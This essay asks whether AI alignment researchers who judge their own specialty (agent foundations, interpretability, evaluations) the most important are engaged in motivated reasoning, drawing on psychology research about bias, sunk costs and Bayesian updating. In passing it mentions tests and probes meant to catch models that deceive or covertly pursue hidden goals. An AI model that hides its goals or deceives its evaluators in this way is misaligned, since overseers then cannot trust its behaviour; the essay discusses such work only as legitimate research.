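# Motivated reasoning in alignment researchers' judgments that their own specialty matters most

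## The claim and the terms needed to discuss it

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and of checking that they do. Researchers come to the field with different training, and many conclude that the problem they trained for is the one the field most needs to solve. They can't all be right, and some may be engaging in motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true, usually without noticing. Others may know something that outsiders don't, or may have chosen their specialty because they already thought it mattered most.

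Alignment theorists want a mathematical account of goals and agency before anyone builds a very capable system. *Wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody can have good reasons to expect such a system's goals to be the right ones unless researchers solve agent foundations (the theorists' name for this project) or come to understand minds well enough in some other way. Interpretability researchers want to see inside the models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei writes that figuring out what models are thinking "seems like a task of overriding importance". Evaluators build tests of what models can do and how they tend to behave. Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals* argues that people have to be able to trust the results because companies' safety policies already rest on such tests, and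 future laws may too. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, an evaluator goes further and argues that tests steer scarce researchers and grants towards the problems where they will do most good, which puts evaluation upstream of every other specialty.

All three arguments are roughly that the rest of the field lacks knowledge it needs until the writer's own problem is solved, but they also conflict with one another. Amodei compares questioning a model to detect deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The Forum writer thinks that schemes for supervising increasingly capable systems prevent particular disasters but don't direct the systems toward anything good. The central assumption of *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is that measurement practice determines what we can say about AI systems at all. Anyone who accepts it will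 want to know how Amodei and the Forum writer propose to check their results.

Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and is not an interpretability specialist, so years spent in the specialty can't explain the essay. But Anthropic made interpretability central from its founding, and the essay mentions both open jobs on the interpretability team and a commercial advantage the company hopes to gain.

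### What the specialties do, and why nobody can rank them

How researchers define alignment can affect which specialty they rank highest. On the usual definition, AI systems should behave in accordance with human intentions or values. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that this doesn't specify a target, because instructions, intentions and values can differ from one another, vary between people, and change over time. Großmann also objects to treating alignment as something that somebody will solve once and for all. A researcher who expects a one-off solution has a reason to begin with foundations, while one who expects endless risk control has a reason to put tests and monitoring first. *The perilous state of frontier AI*, a post from 2026, defines alignment science as machine-learning research on steering and controlling powerful AI systems and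 on understanding and evaluating their risks. Read literally, this definition excludes theorists who never train a model.

Altair's work is an example of what such a theorist does. *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes independent research that Altair began in 2022, in the hope of finding a mathematics that would do for agents what Newton's *Principia* did for moving bodies. Some of the questions are about optimization, which Altair describes as steering a system into a smaller region of its possible states. They include how to measure the amount of optimization happening inside a system, and how to tell whether a machine-learning system is an agent or contains one. The work produces definitions and theorems. *Some summaries of agent foundations work* justifies this kind of research on the grounds that most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a powerful agent pursuing a goal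 nobody wanted, and that the existing models of agents from game theory and reinforcement learning don't seem adequate.

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside an actual model. These involve billions of numbers, and most individual artificial neurons respond to a mix of unrelated concepts. Amodei recounts that researchers used a technique called sparse autoencoders to find combinations of neurons that each track one recognisable concept. They found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and then traced how these combinations activate one another. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the combination for "Dallas" activates one for "Texas", which leads to "Austin".

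Evaluators put a model in a situation and record, for example, whether it can carry out a dangerous task or whether it covertly pursues a goal of its own. Apollo Research (2024) reported that one good suite of tests can take a small team several months of full-time work, and that the tests then available were mostly spot checks that came nowhere near covering all the relevant risks.

Alignment researchers cannot easily tell which specialty matters most by comparing results. Researchers who want to make a model more capable can train it, run it on a benchmark, adjust and repeat. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* why alignment researchers lack this loop. Alignment researchers want to know whether a very advanced system would do serious harm if it had the chance, and nobody can safely give it the chance. Instead, they run honesty tests,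 probe models' internals and experiment on weaker, safer models. They must then judge how far the results apply to the advanced system, and reasonable experts may disagree about that. Bowkis and colleagues include choosing between research directions among the tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the same difficulty as circular. If researchers could reliably measure the gap between a stand-in and the real aim, they could use that measure to design a better stand-in, but they have no such measure for complex aims. The stand-ins also belong to particular specialties, so judging progress by honesty tests will make evaluators look productive, and judging it by probes will do the same for interpretability researchers. A theorist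 can score nothing on either measure and still be right about systems that nobody has built yet.

Researchers' rankings of specialties depend partly on forecasts. Altair calls theory "unusually important" because people may not get more than one chance to build a safe and aligned system, so researchers can't rely on the usual prototypes and experiments to catch the fatal mistake. Altair adds in a footnote that because companies are building such systems anyway, a second group has to study those systems as quickly as possible, and that experiments remain essential for this group. Someone who expects many small failures before any large one will weigh the two groups differently, without necessarily being biased.

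### Four statements that sound alike

"I work on this because it matters most" can stand for at least four different claims:

- My problem is the most important: solving it would help more than solving any other, whoever solves it.
- Work on my problem has the highest marginal value: one more unit of work helps more here than elsewhere, given what others already do.
- My problem is where I have a comparative advantage: of all the work I could do, it is where my output, relative to my output elsewhere, most exceeds other people's.
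- I enjoy it.

Importance, marginal value, comparative advantage and enjoyment call for different evidence. Importance depends on how AI is likely to go wrong. Marginal value also depends on how many people already work on the problem and what they have left undone. Comparative advantage depends on the researcher and on the other people who might do the job. Researchers need no argument to know that they enjoy their work, so they can easily mistake enjoyment for one of the other three.

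Altair's agenda shows how far they can separate. Altair thinks that a marginal person, meaning the next typical recruit, would do more good by helping to slow AI development down than by joining agent foundations. Altair works on agent foundations anyway, because the difference is not enough "to counter my comparative advantage in theorizing". Now suppose that slowing AI down is also the more important problem, so that success there would help more, whoever achieved it. The claim that agent foundations matters most is then false. Altair's comparative advantage in theory survives untouched, since it depends on what Altair can do compared with other people and not on the size of the prize. (Whether an advantage of this kind is large enough to settle a career is a matter of arithmetic, and a separate question.)

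The same page also mixes the claims together. Altair sets aside functional decision theory and game theory, two core topics of the field, for three reasons: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for this kind of theory, has covered them fairly thoroughly; they have never much interested Altair; and they don't feel important to the questions Altair finds compelling. The first reason concerns marginal value, the second enjoyment, and the third importance, though only importance to questions that Altair chose partly out of interest. Altair isn't being dishonest and is more candid than most, but a reader can't tell which reason led Altair to set the topics aside, and Altair may not be able to either.

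### Wanting a conclusion and seeing only one

Psychologists' standard account of motivated reasoning comes from Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes the goal of reaching the right answer, whatever it is, from the goal of reaching a particular answer. Either goal affects which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person uses. Someone who wants a particular answer searches memory for material that supports it, and may combine what they find into a new theory. For example, people who want to believe they will do well academically may recall more of their successes than their failures, and may work out why their personality suits them to study.

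In Kunda's account, people draw the conclusion they want only if they can "muster up the evidence necessary to support it", enough to persuade a dispassionate observer. When they can't, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. They think they are being objective because they don't notice that they would have recalled different memories if they had wanted a different conclusion.

A researcher who reasons this way believes what they say and has arguments for it. Rationalization means giving reasons for a conclusion one reached on other grounds. The reasons may be quite good, but the way the researcher collected them is at fault. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reports that motivated reasoning seems particularly common where information is ambiguous, and alignment has plenty of ambiguous information because it works through stand-ins. The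 possible motives the paper lists include protecting one's identity, material gain, and enjoying what one is currently doing.

A specialist can also reach the same conclusion with no wish involved. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan called this habit the law of the instrument in 1964, and compared the scientist to a small boy with a hammer, who discovers that whatever he meets "needs pounding". The blog post *Give a Small Boy a Hammer* (2011) reproduces the passage, including an example that could almost be about alignment. Several psychologists have to select candidates for pilot training. One conducts long interviews, another uses projective tests, and another runs statistics on questionnaires. A fourth declares the problem a practical one, beyond a science that can't yet predict what a rat will do in a maze. Yet another sits apart from them all, at work on a mathematical model of human learning.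 (The psychologist Abraham Maslow gave the idea its popular form in 1966, in which a person whose only tool is a hammer is tempted to treat everything as a nail.)

Kaplan didn't think the habit was entirely harmful, because somebody has to push each technique as far as it will go. He objected to refusing to call the other techniques science. Looking back on his book in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Kaplan (1980) wrote that the growth of science depends above all on scientists' belief in the worth of their work.

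He did think that training always has a drawback, which he called by an older phrase, "trained incapacity". Wais's *Trained Incapacity* traces the phrase to a 1914 book by the economist Thorstein Veblen. Veblen gave two causes for businessmen's failure to appreciate the needs of industry as a whole. One was an inability that their training had produced. The other, which he suspected might be the larger, was a habitual and conventionally respectable disregard for anything but money. The critic Kenneth Burke later illustrated the inability with chickens that have learned to come to a bell for food and so also come when the bell means punishment. Their mistake can be explained without supposing that they are refusing to face reality.

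"Professional deformation", which Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, credits to the sociologist Daniel Warnotte, is a similar term for the tendency to look at everything from the standpoint of one's own profession. Merton argues that officials' resistance to changes in their routines is too easily attributed to vested interest. Pride of craft, which even pickpockets have, may matter more. It is neither a gap in training nor calculation, but it counts as a motive by Kunda's definition because it gives a person a preference about the answer.

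The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A motivated reasoner's conclusion should change once the wish behind it is gone, but a researcher who has learned only one set of tools will keep seeing the same problem, whatever they want to be true. Trying to be accurate may not help that researcher much either, because, as Kunda notes, wanting to be accurate reduces bias only in people who already have a better way of reasoning and recognise it as better.

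It is hard to tell whether a given person's judgment comes from what they want to be true or from what they already believe. Someone with ten years in interpretability usually believes that interpretability matters and also wants it to. Critics in the 1970s raised this problem against the whole early literature, arguing that what looked like wishful thinking could just as well be people judging new claims by what they already believed. Hutmacher and colleagues think it plausible that both usually play a part. They warn against explanations that are "too hot", which assume a motive without demonstrating one, and those that are "too cold", which leave motives out.

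People hold four views about specialists' confidence in their own specialty. Some think specialists rationalize because they want their years of training to have been well spent. Others think specialists rank their problem highest because they understand it better than outsiders do, or because they were already convinced that it mattered most when they chose it. A third group thinks the ranking matters less than it seems, since people should mostly work where their training gives them an advantage, whether or not the problem is the most important one. A fourth group defends the partisanship, arguing that a field makes better progress when every serious approach has committed advocates.

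## The case that specialists rationalize

People who hold this view claim that a researcher makes many small judgment calls before concluding "my problem matters most", and that each call can be slightly biased towards the answer the researcher would like. In alignment, little is strong enough to correct this bias. The claim doesn't require accusing anyone of lying, or even of reasoning badly at any particular step.

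Suppose a funder asks an interpretability researcher with ten years in the field which kind of alignment work most needs money. The researcher has to decide what to read, how good it is, what "most needs" means and whose opinion to trust, and will do much of this from memory. Bias can enter at each step.

### Where the bias gets in

In the usual experiment on choosing what to read, people state a view or make a decision, then pick articles from a list of titles, half of which support their position. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled 91 studies of this kind, with just under 8,000 participants, and found a moderate preference for agreeable material, with a standardized difference (d) of 0.36. By the paper's conversion formula, the odds of picking the agreeable item are e^(1.81 × 0.36), or about 1.9 to 1. Describing this result to the University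 of Illinois news bureau, Dolores Albarracín said that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

The preference for agreeable material was stronger when people held their view with conviction or tied it to their values, as a lot of alignment researchers do. In one of the experiments it was also much stronger when people picked articles one after another (d = 1.25) than when they picked them all at once (d = 0.40), and researchers read the alignment literature one piece after another. But the preference reversed when opposing material helped people with a goal, such as preparing for a debate, so a researcher who has to answer a critic will read that critic's work. Experienced researchers also know most of the opposing arguments already, so their choice is more about which arguments to spend time thinking through.

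Reading selectively seems to skew what people believe. In the experiments reported in *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, participants could see how accurate each source was, and accuracy mattered most to them. But many also liked sources that leaned towards good news, and most of these people would give up some accuracy to get it. They tended to end up with rosier beliefs, which they held more confidently.

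Next, the researcher has to judge what they have read. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, ran two experiments on this, with 126 and 136 students from introductory politics courses. Each student gave their views on gun control or affirmative action, then saw a board of 16 hidden arguments labelled only by source, such as the National Rifle Association, and could open eight. Taber and Lodge told the students to be even-handed because they would have to explain the issue to others. The most knowledgeable third still chose like-minded sources 70–75% of the time.

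The students then switched issues and rated four arguments for and four against. Those who knew a lot or felt strongly rated their own side's arguments as stronger, and spent 25–50% longer on the other side's. In the second experiment, students also wrote down their thoughts, which showed that they had spent the extra time finding fault. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had already found that people spend longer on arguments they disagree with, try more often to refute them and rate them as weaker. Taber and Lodge remark that scientists, too, accept results that confirm a hypothesis and pick apart the ones that don't. It is easy to imagine an interpretability researcher asking whether a probe was badly trained when it fails to detect deception, but simply writing up the result when it succeeds.

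The average effect is modest. Ditto and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, pooled studies of political bias and found a correlation of 0.245 between people's politics and how they treated otherwise similar information, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) hardly differed.

Some of this may reflect what people already believed, as critics objected in the 1970s, but a few experiments better separate the effect of wanting a conclusion from the effect of prior belief. In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) used a puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Most people look for cards that fit the rule, when they should also look for one that could break it. For a rule like "everyone with this trait dies young", they need to check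 someone who died old. About 15% of people normally chose correctly, but about half did when the rule implied that they themselves would die early or that an unflattering stereotype about them was true. This means that many people who would normally fail the task are able to solve it, and do so when they dislike the conclusion.

Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of Preferences and Priors*, asked people to rate the methods of scientific studies, and compared these ratings with a baseline in which people didn't know the results. Ratings were much lower when the results went against people's politics and beliefs. Celniker and Ditto also measured people's prior beliefs, and found that what people wanted to be true affected their ratings separately from what they already believed. Even a trivial attachment may be enough to bias judgment. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) falsely told people that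 a personality test had matched them to a national character, assigned them to a team such as "team France", and found a small but reliable bias in how they judged misinformation. A researcher's attachment to the people they have published with for a decade is presumably stronger.

The evidence on memory is weaker. When prompted, people may recall arguments they agree with about 10% better than those they disagree with, but some studies find no difference and a few find the opposite. Prompted recall is also only partly relevant here, because a researcher writing a grant application has no list to recall and looks for whatever will help.

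Choosing a standard of importance probably leaves the most room for bias, and nobody has measured it well. Two 2022 estimates of the risk from AI show how much a framing can do. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, listed six things that must all happen for a catastrophe, multiplied their probabilities and got about 5%. Nate Soares, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, listed things that must all go right to avoid one, and put the risk above 90%. Now take someone who gives every item on a six-item list a 60% chance. The chance of all six is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If the list is of steps to catastrophe, this person thinks we'll probably be fine, and if it is of conditions for survival, they think we're probably doomed. (Carlsmith and Soares argue for their individual numbers at length, so the framing isn't doing all the work.)

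Each specialty has its own measure of progress and its own way of framing the problem, which tends to favor that specialty. Someone who starts by asking how anyone would know that a model is deceiving them is asking a fair question, but has more or less chosen interpretability before looking at any evidence.

Finally, the researcher consults people they respect, most of whom they will have worked with. If five interpretability researchers agree, that isn't necessarily five independent pieces of evidence, because they may have been listening to each other for years. Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, let people see one another's estimates of factual quantities. The estimates converged without becoming more accurate as a group, and people grew more confident in them.

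### Multiplying the biases

No experiment has followed anyone through all of these stages. One alignment researcher, who previously studied the brain basis of cognitive bias, has tried to estimate the total effect by giving each stage a factor that multiplies the odds of the favoured conclusion. The table shows the results for a typical participant in these studies and for a caricature of the average scientist, who takes care to read both sides but is attached to a framing.

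| Stage | Average scientist | Typical participant | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a framing | 1.25 | 1.25 | Guess |
| Selecting evidence | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 from the pooled experiments; 1.1 a guess |
| Judging evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 | Rough conversion from studies of political bias |
| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 | Loosely based on recall studies |
| The same four biases in people one trusts | 1.7 | 3.1 | Mostly guesses |
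| Product | 2.9 | 9.0 | |
| Product after allowing for biases that don't all push the same way | 2.3 | 6.6 | Guess |
| What an unbiased 50% turns into | about 70% | about 87% | |

The same researcher thinks someone who works very hard to avoid bias might end up at 58%, and doesn't claim to be that careful.

Even the measured figure, 1.9, needs some caution. It is a ratio of articles chosen, and people who read twice as many articles on one side don't necessarily double the odds they give that side. Suppose every argument multiplies the odds by 1.2 in its own direction. Someone who reads eight arguments for their specialty and four against will shift the odds by 1.2⁴, or about 2.1. If they go on to read sixteen and eight, the shift is 1.2⁸, or about 4.3. But someone who knows that their reading is lopsided can discount for it, and the factor might then be close to 1. So the totals could be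 far off in either direction. A more robust conclusion is that several small pushes in the same direction multiply, and a researcher who checks any one of them will find it too small to worry about.

An example from outside AI involves an analyst who consulted in the 1990s for a startup developing a medical device, and published a study of whether the device was worth its cost. The company was honest. It never pressed for a particular result, and the contract didn't require the analyst to show it the paper before publication, but it did pay very well and offer trips to nice places. About a decade later, after the relationship had ended amicably, the analyst reread the paper and saw that nearly every choice in it slightly favored the device. Its base case was closer to a best case. Peer reviewers had missed this because each estimate was reasonable on its own. The analyst had missed it too,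 and remembered feeling entirely objective while writing.

If a study like this multiplies ten parameters together and the analyst shades each by 7%, the result is almost twice as favourable as it should be (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97). The case for an alignment specialty also depends on parameters, such as how soon very capable systems will arrive, how likely they are to deceive people, whether companies will act on a warning, and how much progress another ten researchers would make. Hardly anyone could tell whether an estimate of one of these was 7% too high. The analyst example is one person's recollection and involved a financial motive, but that motive was only a consulting fee, whereas a specialist has a career at stake.

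### Sunk expertise

The ten years a researcher spent training are gone whether or not they stay in the specialty. Their next decision should depend only on what they can still achieve with the resulting skills, but people find it hard to think this way.

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running a company that was 90% of the way through a $10 million project to build a plane that radar can't detect. A competitor then starts selling one that is faster and cheaper. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last million. In a version that didn't mention the money already spent, only 10 of 60 said they would spend a million on the same inferior plane. In a field experiment, Arkes and Blumer arranged for some buyers of theatre season tickets to get an unexpected discount. People who had paid full price went to more of the plays over the following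 months.

In research on sunk costs, people who had already put money into a project gave it a better chance of success than people who judged the same project without having invested. Past spending changed their forecasts as well as their willingness to continue. This matters for specialists because researchers' rankings of specialties depend heavily on forecasts. Economics courses, which teach students to ignore sunk costs, didn't reduce the effect.

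In Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students chose which of two company divisions should get research money, learned how it had performed, and then divided another $20 million between the two. Students whose chosen division had done badly gave it about $13 million, while students who took over after someone else had made the same bad choice gave that division about $9 million. In alignment, the same effect would make the founder of a research agenda slower to abandon it than someone who joined later, even when both see the same disappointing results.

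These experiments concern money, and specialists have mostly spent time. Soman (2001), in *The mental accounting of sunk time costs*, found that people often ignore time they have spent, but that the sunk-cost effect returned when the experimenter made it easy to count time like money. Training may also be a poor example of a sunk cost, since the skill can still be useful. So the sunk-cost experiments alone probably don't explain much of a specialist's loyalty.

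Researchers have other things to lose, though, and these lie in the future. An interpretability researcher who concludes that evaluations matter more, and acts on it, goes from being an authority to being a beginner. Their papers matter less, and so do their students' papers. They may also have to find a new answer when people ask what they do. Hart and colleagues counted people as highly committed to a view if, for instance, they had freely put a lot of time or effort into it or had to justify it to an audience, and a researcher with a published agenda has done both. (They also found less bias among people who felt confident in their view. A secure professor may therefore read critics more willingly than an anxious postdoc, which isn't what a simple story about vested interests would predict.)

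### If ten groups each put themselves first

Suppose alignment has ten specialties of equal size, and everyone in each thinks their own problem is the most important. Only one problem can be the most important, so at least nine groups are wrong, and all ten are wrong if the most important problem is one that nobody works on. This would follow even if every researcher were perfectly honest and had no preference about which problem mattered most.

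At most one of the ten groups can be right that its specialty matters most, so their confidence in their own claims should average no more than 10%. If members of every group are 60% sure, they are too confident on average. Any one group may have good grounds for more than 10% confidence, but it needs some reason to think its grounds are better than those of the other nine, who also think theirs are better. A detailed argument isn't enough, since every group has one.

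The argument depends on researchers claiming that their specialty matters most, which can't be true of all ten groups. They could all be right that they have a comparative advantage in what they do. Even if nine of the ten groups are wrong about importance, most of the field is right if 60% of researchers work in the specialty that does matter most. We also can't tell from the count which groups are wrong or why. But since we would hear specialists in every problem, including the unimportant ones, say that theirs matters most, their saying so tells us very little on its own.

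### Best by two standards at once

A related argument applies to a single person. Suppose Oliver loves opera and has concluded that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. Eleanor says she cares mostly about human welfare, and Oliver replies that giving to the opera is best for human welfare too. Eleanor should be suspicious even before she hears his reasons. When someone finds that what they already favoured is also best by a new standard, this is usually called suspicious convergence.

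The same option need not come top by both standards, even though the two may be related, since things that are good for the arts are often good for people. People who run fast also tend to throw far, because both depend on general fitness, yet the best sprinter is hardly ever the best discus thrower. One reason is that there are trade-offs at the top, where athletes train for one event at the expense of the other. The other reason is chance. Many options do nearly as well as the winner by the first standard, and one of them will probably have some extra quality that counts under the second.

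The effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose scores on both standards follow a bell curve and the correlation between them is 0.5, which is fairly strong. With two options, the winner on one standard also wins on the other two times in three. With ten options this falls to about three times in ten, and with a hundred to about one in ten. Without other information, the winner on the first standard is still the best guess for the winner on the second, but with ten or more options that guess is usually wrong.

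It is less surprising for one option to come out best on two standards when there are few serious options or when the standards are almost the same. The best runner over 100 metres, for example, may well be the best over 200. Heavy tails, where a few options are vastly better than the rest, also make it less surprising, because a big enough lead on one standard can survive a lot of noise on the other. Research may well have heavy tails, with a few ideas accounting for much of the progress, but a specialist who appeals to them still has to show that their own specialty is the one in the tail.

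In alignment, a student might take up interpretability because neural networks are fascinating and a good lab has a place. Some years later, the student becomes convinced that the priority is preventing a catastrophe from systems much more capable than today's. This new standard ought to change how the student ranks specialties, but interpretability comes out on top again. The same thing could happen to a mathematician who finds that the decisive problem is mathematical. The student's conclusion is much less suspicious if they worried about catastrophe first and chose interpretability because of it, so the order of events is one test that can help distinguish bias from inside knowledge.

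The arguments that people give in these cases tend to stop early. An interpretability researcher points out, correctly, that interpretability would help catch a deceptive model and that the alternatives are speculative. They don't ask whether interpretability is any less speculative as a way of preventing catastrophe, or whether evaluators would catch more deception with the same money. They treat a reason to think the work is useful as a reason to think it is the most useful. The more modest claim that their specialty is well worth funding would hardly be suspicious, because if two standards correlate, the best option on one will usually be pretty good on the other.

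As with the ten groups, this doesn't show that any particular specialist is wrong. Oliver may be biased and also right about the opera. The calculation gives only the probability that such a claim is true before anyone looks at the reasons for it, and strong reasons can outweigh a low starting probability. Eleanor should probably keep talking to him, since he knows a lot about opera.

### Whether experts are worse than other people

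Some people make the stronger claim that clever, well-informed people are more biased than everyone else because they are better at inventing justifications. If so, alignment researchers would be especially prone to bias. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013) popularized this claim. Kahan and his colleagues gave people a small table of results from a fictional study and asked what it showed, which took some arithmetic to work out. When the study was about a skin cream, more numerate people did better. When it was about gun control and the right answer went against their politics, numeracy stopped helping, and the gap between the two sides was widest among the most numerate people.

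The motivated numeracy effect hasn't held up well. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning in general but no such effect of numeracy. Kahan objected, in emails published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), that their sample differed from the original in size and makeup, so the study shouldn't count as a failed replication. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, set out to meet this reasonable objection. They recruited 2,355 people, about twice the original sample, from a nationally representative American panel, after checking with one of the original authors that the panel was suitable, and added four political topics.

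People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numerate people read it better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the bias appeared among the less numerate half but not clearly among the rest. Stagnaro and colleagues count one earlier independent success, six failures (one only partial) and three mixed results. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) report reproducing the numeracy effect among 746 Western Europeans, but without the greater polarization that had made it alarming.

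Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, tried a different method. Participants rated how likely 16 political statements were to be true. After each rating they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was right two times in three, and later they rated the statements again. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 60% and sees TRUE should move to 75%, since (0.6 × ⅔) / (0.6 × ⅔ + 0.4 × ⅓) = 0.75. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the correct figure, both in this study of 501 people and in a second study of 1,004 who judged the signals' reliability for themselves. The association was small, and there was little sign that higher scorers favoured their own party more. The statements were about milder issues than gun control or affirmative action, though, so Tappin and colleagues don't rule out a different result on entrenched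 issues.

Taber and Lodge found that their most knowledgeable students were the most biased, but they measured knowledge of politics, while the later studies measured skill with numbers or a habit of careful thinking, so the findings may not conflict. Tappin and colleagues also point out that Taber and Lodge had no benchmark for how far an unbiased student should have changed their views. An alignment specialist is likely to have both a habit of careful thinking and a large stock of objections to rival approaches. Nobody has shown that this combination makes people more biased than average. But the 9.3-point bias in Stagnaro and colleagues' study was about as large among numerate people as among everyone else, so ability doesn't seem to remove it either.

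Ability may help more when people are made to use it. Ballarini and Sloman had some participants consider competing readings of the table before answering. The numerate ones were more likely than the others to choose the correct reading, even when it contradicted their beliefs.

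## The case that specialists know more or chose by conviction

The experiments on bias show that people can talk themselves into a conclusion, but not that alignment researchers have done so. Researchers with no stake in the answer could also come to believe that their own problem matters most. They may have chosen it because it looked the most important, learned things from working on it that outsiders don't know, or started from different assumptions about AI.

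### Joining the field that looks best

In a simple model, ten alignment specialties are equally important, each worth 50 points. A thousand newcomers, who don't know this, read about every specialty and estimate its importance. Their estimates are right on average, but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each newcomer joins the specialty they rated highest.

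About a hundred people join each specialty, and everybody rates their own highest. On average they give it 65 points, the runner-up 60, and the other nine (including the runner-up) a mean of 48. A survey would find that the members of every specialty rate it 17 points higher than outsiders do. Everyone in the model wanted only to find the best field, but the result looks a lot like bias.

People who leave a specialty can have the same effect. Suppose 60 of 100 evaluators think evaluations matter most, and half of the other 40 leave for something they consider more important. The share who think evaluations matter most rises from 60% to 75%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

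The defence that researchers chose their specialty by conviction fits someone who gave up another career because they were worried about AI and then compared the options. A student who took up interpretability because a good lab had a place will need one of the other defences.

### What outsiders haven't seen

An interpretability researcher may have seen dozens of probes work or fail, including many that nobody wrote up, and may have a sense of which results would hold up in a larger model. Someone who has spent months building a suite of tests knows how much it misses better than people who only read about it. If this experience suggests that a specialty is more promising than it looks, outsiders are wrong to attribute the specialist's confidence to bias. But they can't easily check, because acquiring the same experience would take years.

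This defence is hard to reconcile with the previous one. The newcomers in the model joined their specialty because they overestimated it. Suppose that ten years of work teach them its true value, 50, while they learn nothing more about the other nine. Their second choice still looks like 60 on average, and about 99 in 100 of them should now want to move. The rest would be those for whom no more than one of the ten original impressions was above 50, which has a chance of 11/1,024.

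People who chose a specialty by conviction, took their first impressions at face value and then learned from experience should on average have become less enthusiastic. Specialties presumably differ in importance, so disappointment should be less common than if they all mattered equally. If the veterans of a specialty are as convinced as its newcomers, the specialty may have turned out well, or the doubters may have left. The veterans may also have learned a lot about their methods but very little about whether the work matters, or they may not have wanted to know.

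### Starting from different assumptions

A person's prior is how likely they think a claim is before seeing new evidence. Bayesian updating revises the prior by multiplying the odds on the claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose an interpretability researcher is 80% sure that interpretability matters most (odds of 4 to 1), and an evaluator gives it 20% (1 to 4). A team then reports that a probe detected a model hiding a goal. Both agree that such a result is twice as likely if interpretability matters most. The researcher moves to 8 to 1, or 89%, and the evaluator to 1 to 2, or 33%. They are still 56 percentage points apart, even though they applied the same rule to the same evidence.

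They may also disagree about whether the study was sound, without either being unfair. Suppose they both think that half of such studies are sound, that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and that an unsound one gets it half the time. The study finds that probes can catch deception. Someone who was 90% sure that they can't would have given a sound study an 18% chance of finding this (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), and an unsound one a 50% chance. This person should now think the study is 26% likely to be sound, since 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5) ≈ 0.26. Someone who was 90% sure that probes can catch deception should think it is 62% likely to be sound.

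So Taber and Lodge's students weren't necessarily breaking any rule when they rated their own side's arguments as stronger. Tappin and Gadsby (2019), in *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, argue that such ratings neither refute nor support the idea that people update roughly as Bayesians. They also review experiments on whether contrary evidence makes people more confident in what they already believed, which would be much harder to excuse. This seems to be rare, and it never happened in one series of five experiments with more than 10,000 people and 52 political topics.

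Differences in whom people trust can also look like motivated reasoning. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, consider why American Democrats and Republicans disagree about climate change, which many people explain by motivated reasoning. In a Bayesian account, how far new information moves someone depends on how much it differs from what they believed, how sure they were, and how credible they find it. Bayes' rule doesn't determine whom they should find credible. Someone who dismisses a scientific report on climate change and accepts a newspaper article calling climate change a hoax may be protecting a belief, but a person who only wants the truth would do the same if they distrusted scientists and trusted the newspaper.

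Druckman and McGrath conclude that most of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change fits both explanations. This means we can't determine from these studies how common motivated reasoning is, not that it is rare. They say the same about people who choose media they agree with, since these people may expect those sources to be more accurate. A theorist who skips the latest interpretability paper may likewise think that a method tested on today's models will fail on much more capable ones. If so, showing that the method keeps working as models improve might change the theorist's mind, but urging the theorist to be open-minded won't help.

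Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, shows how close the two explanations are mathematically. Let qᵢ be the probability that an impartial person would give to possibility i, and let vᵢ be how much somebody would enjoy believing it. Little assumes that this person trades the enjoyment off against the cost of straying from the impartial probabilities. They end up believing

pᵢ = qᵢ e^(vᵢ) / Σⱼ qⱼ e^(vⱼ).

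In this model, motivated reasoners multiply the probability of each possibility by a factor that grows with how pleasant it is, then rescale the probabilities so they sum to one. Bayes' rule has the same form, except that the factor is the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) uses a similar model, in which motivated reasoners act as if they had received one extra signal in favour of what they want to believe.

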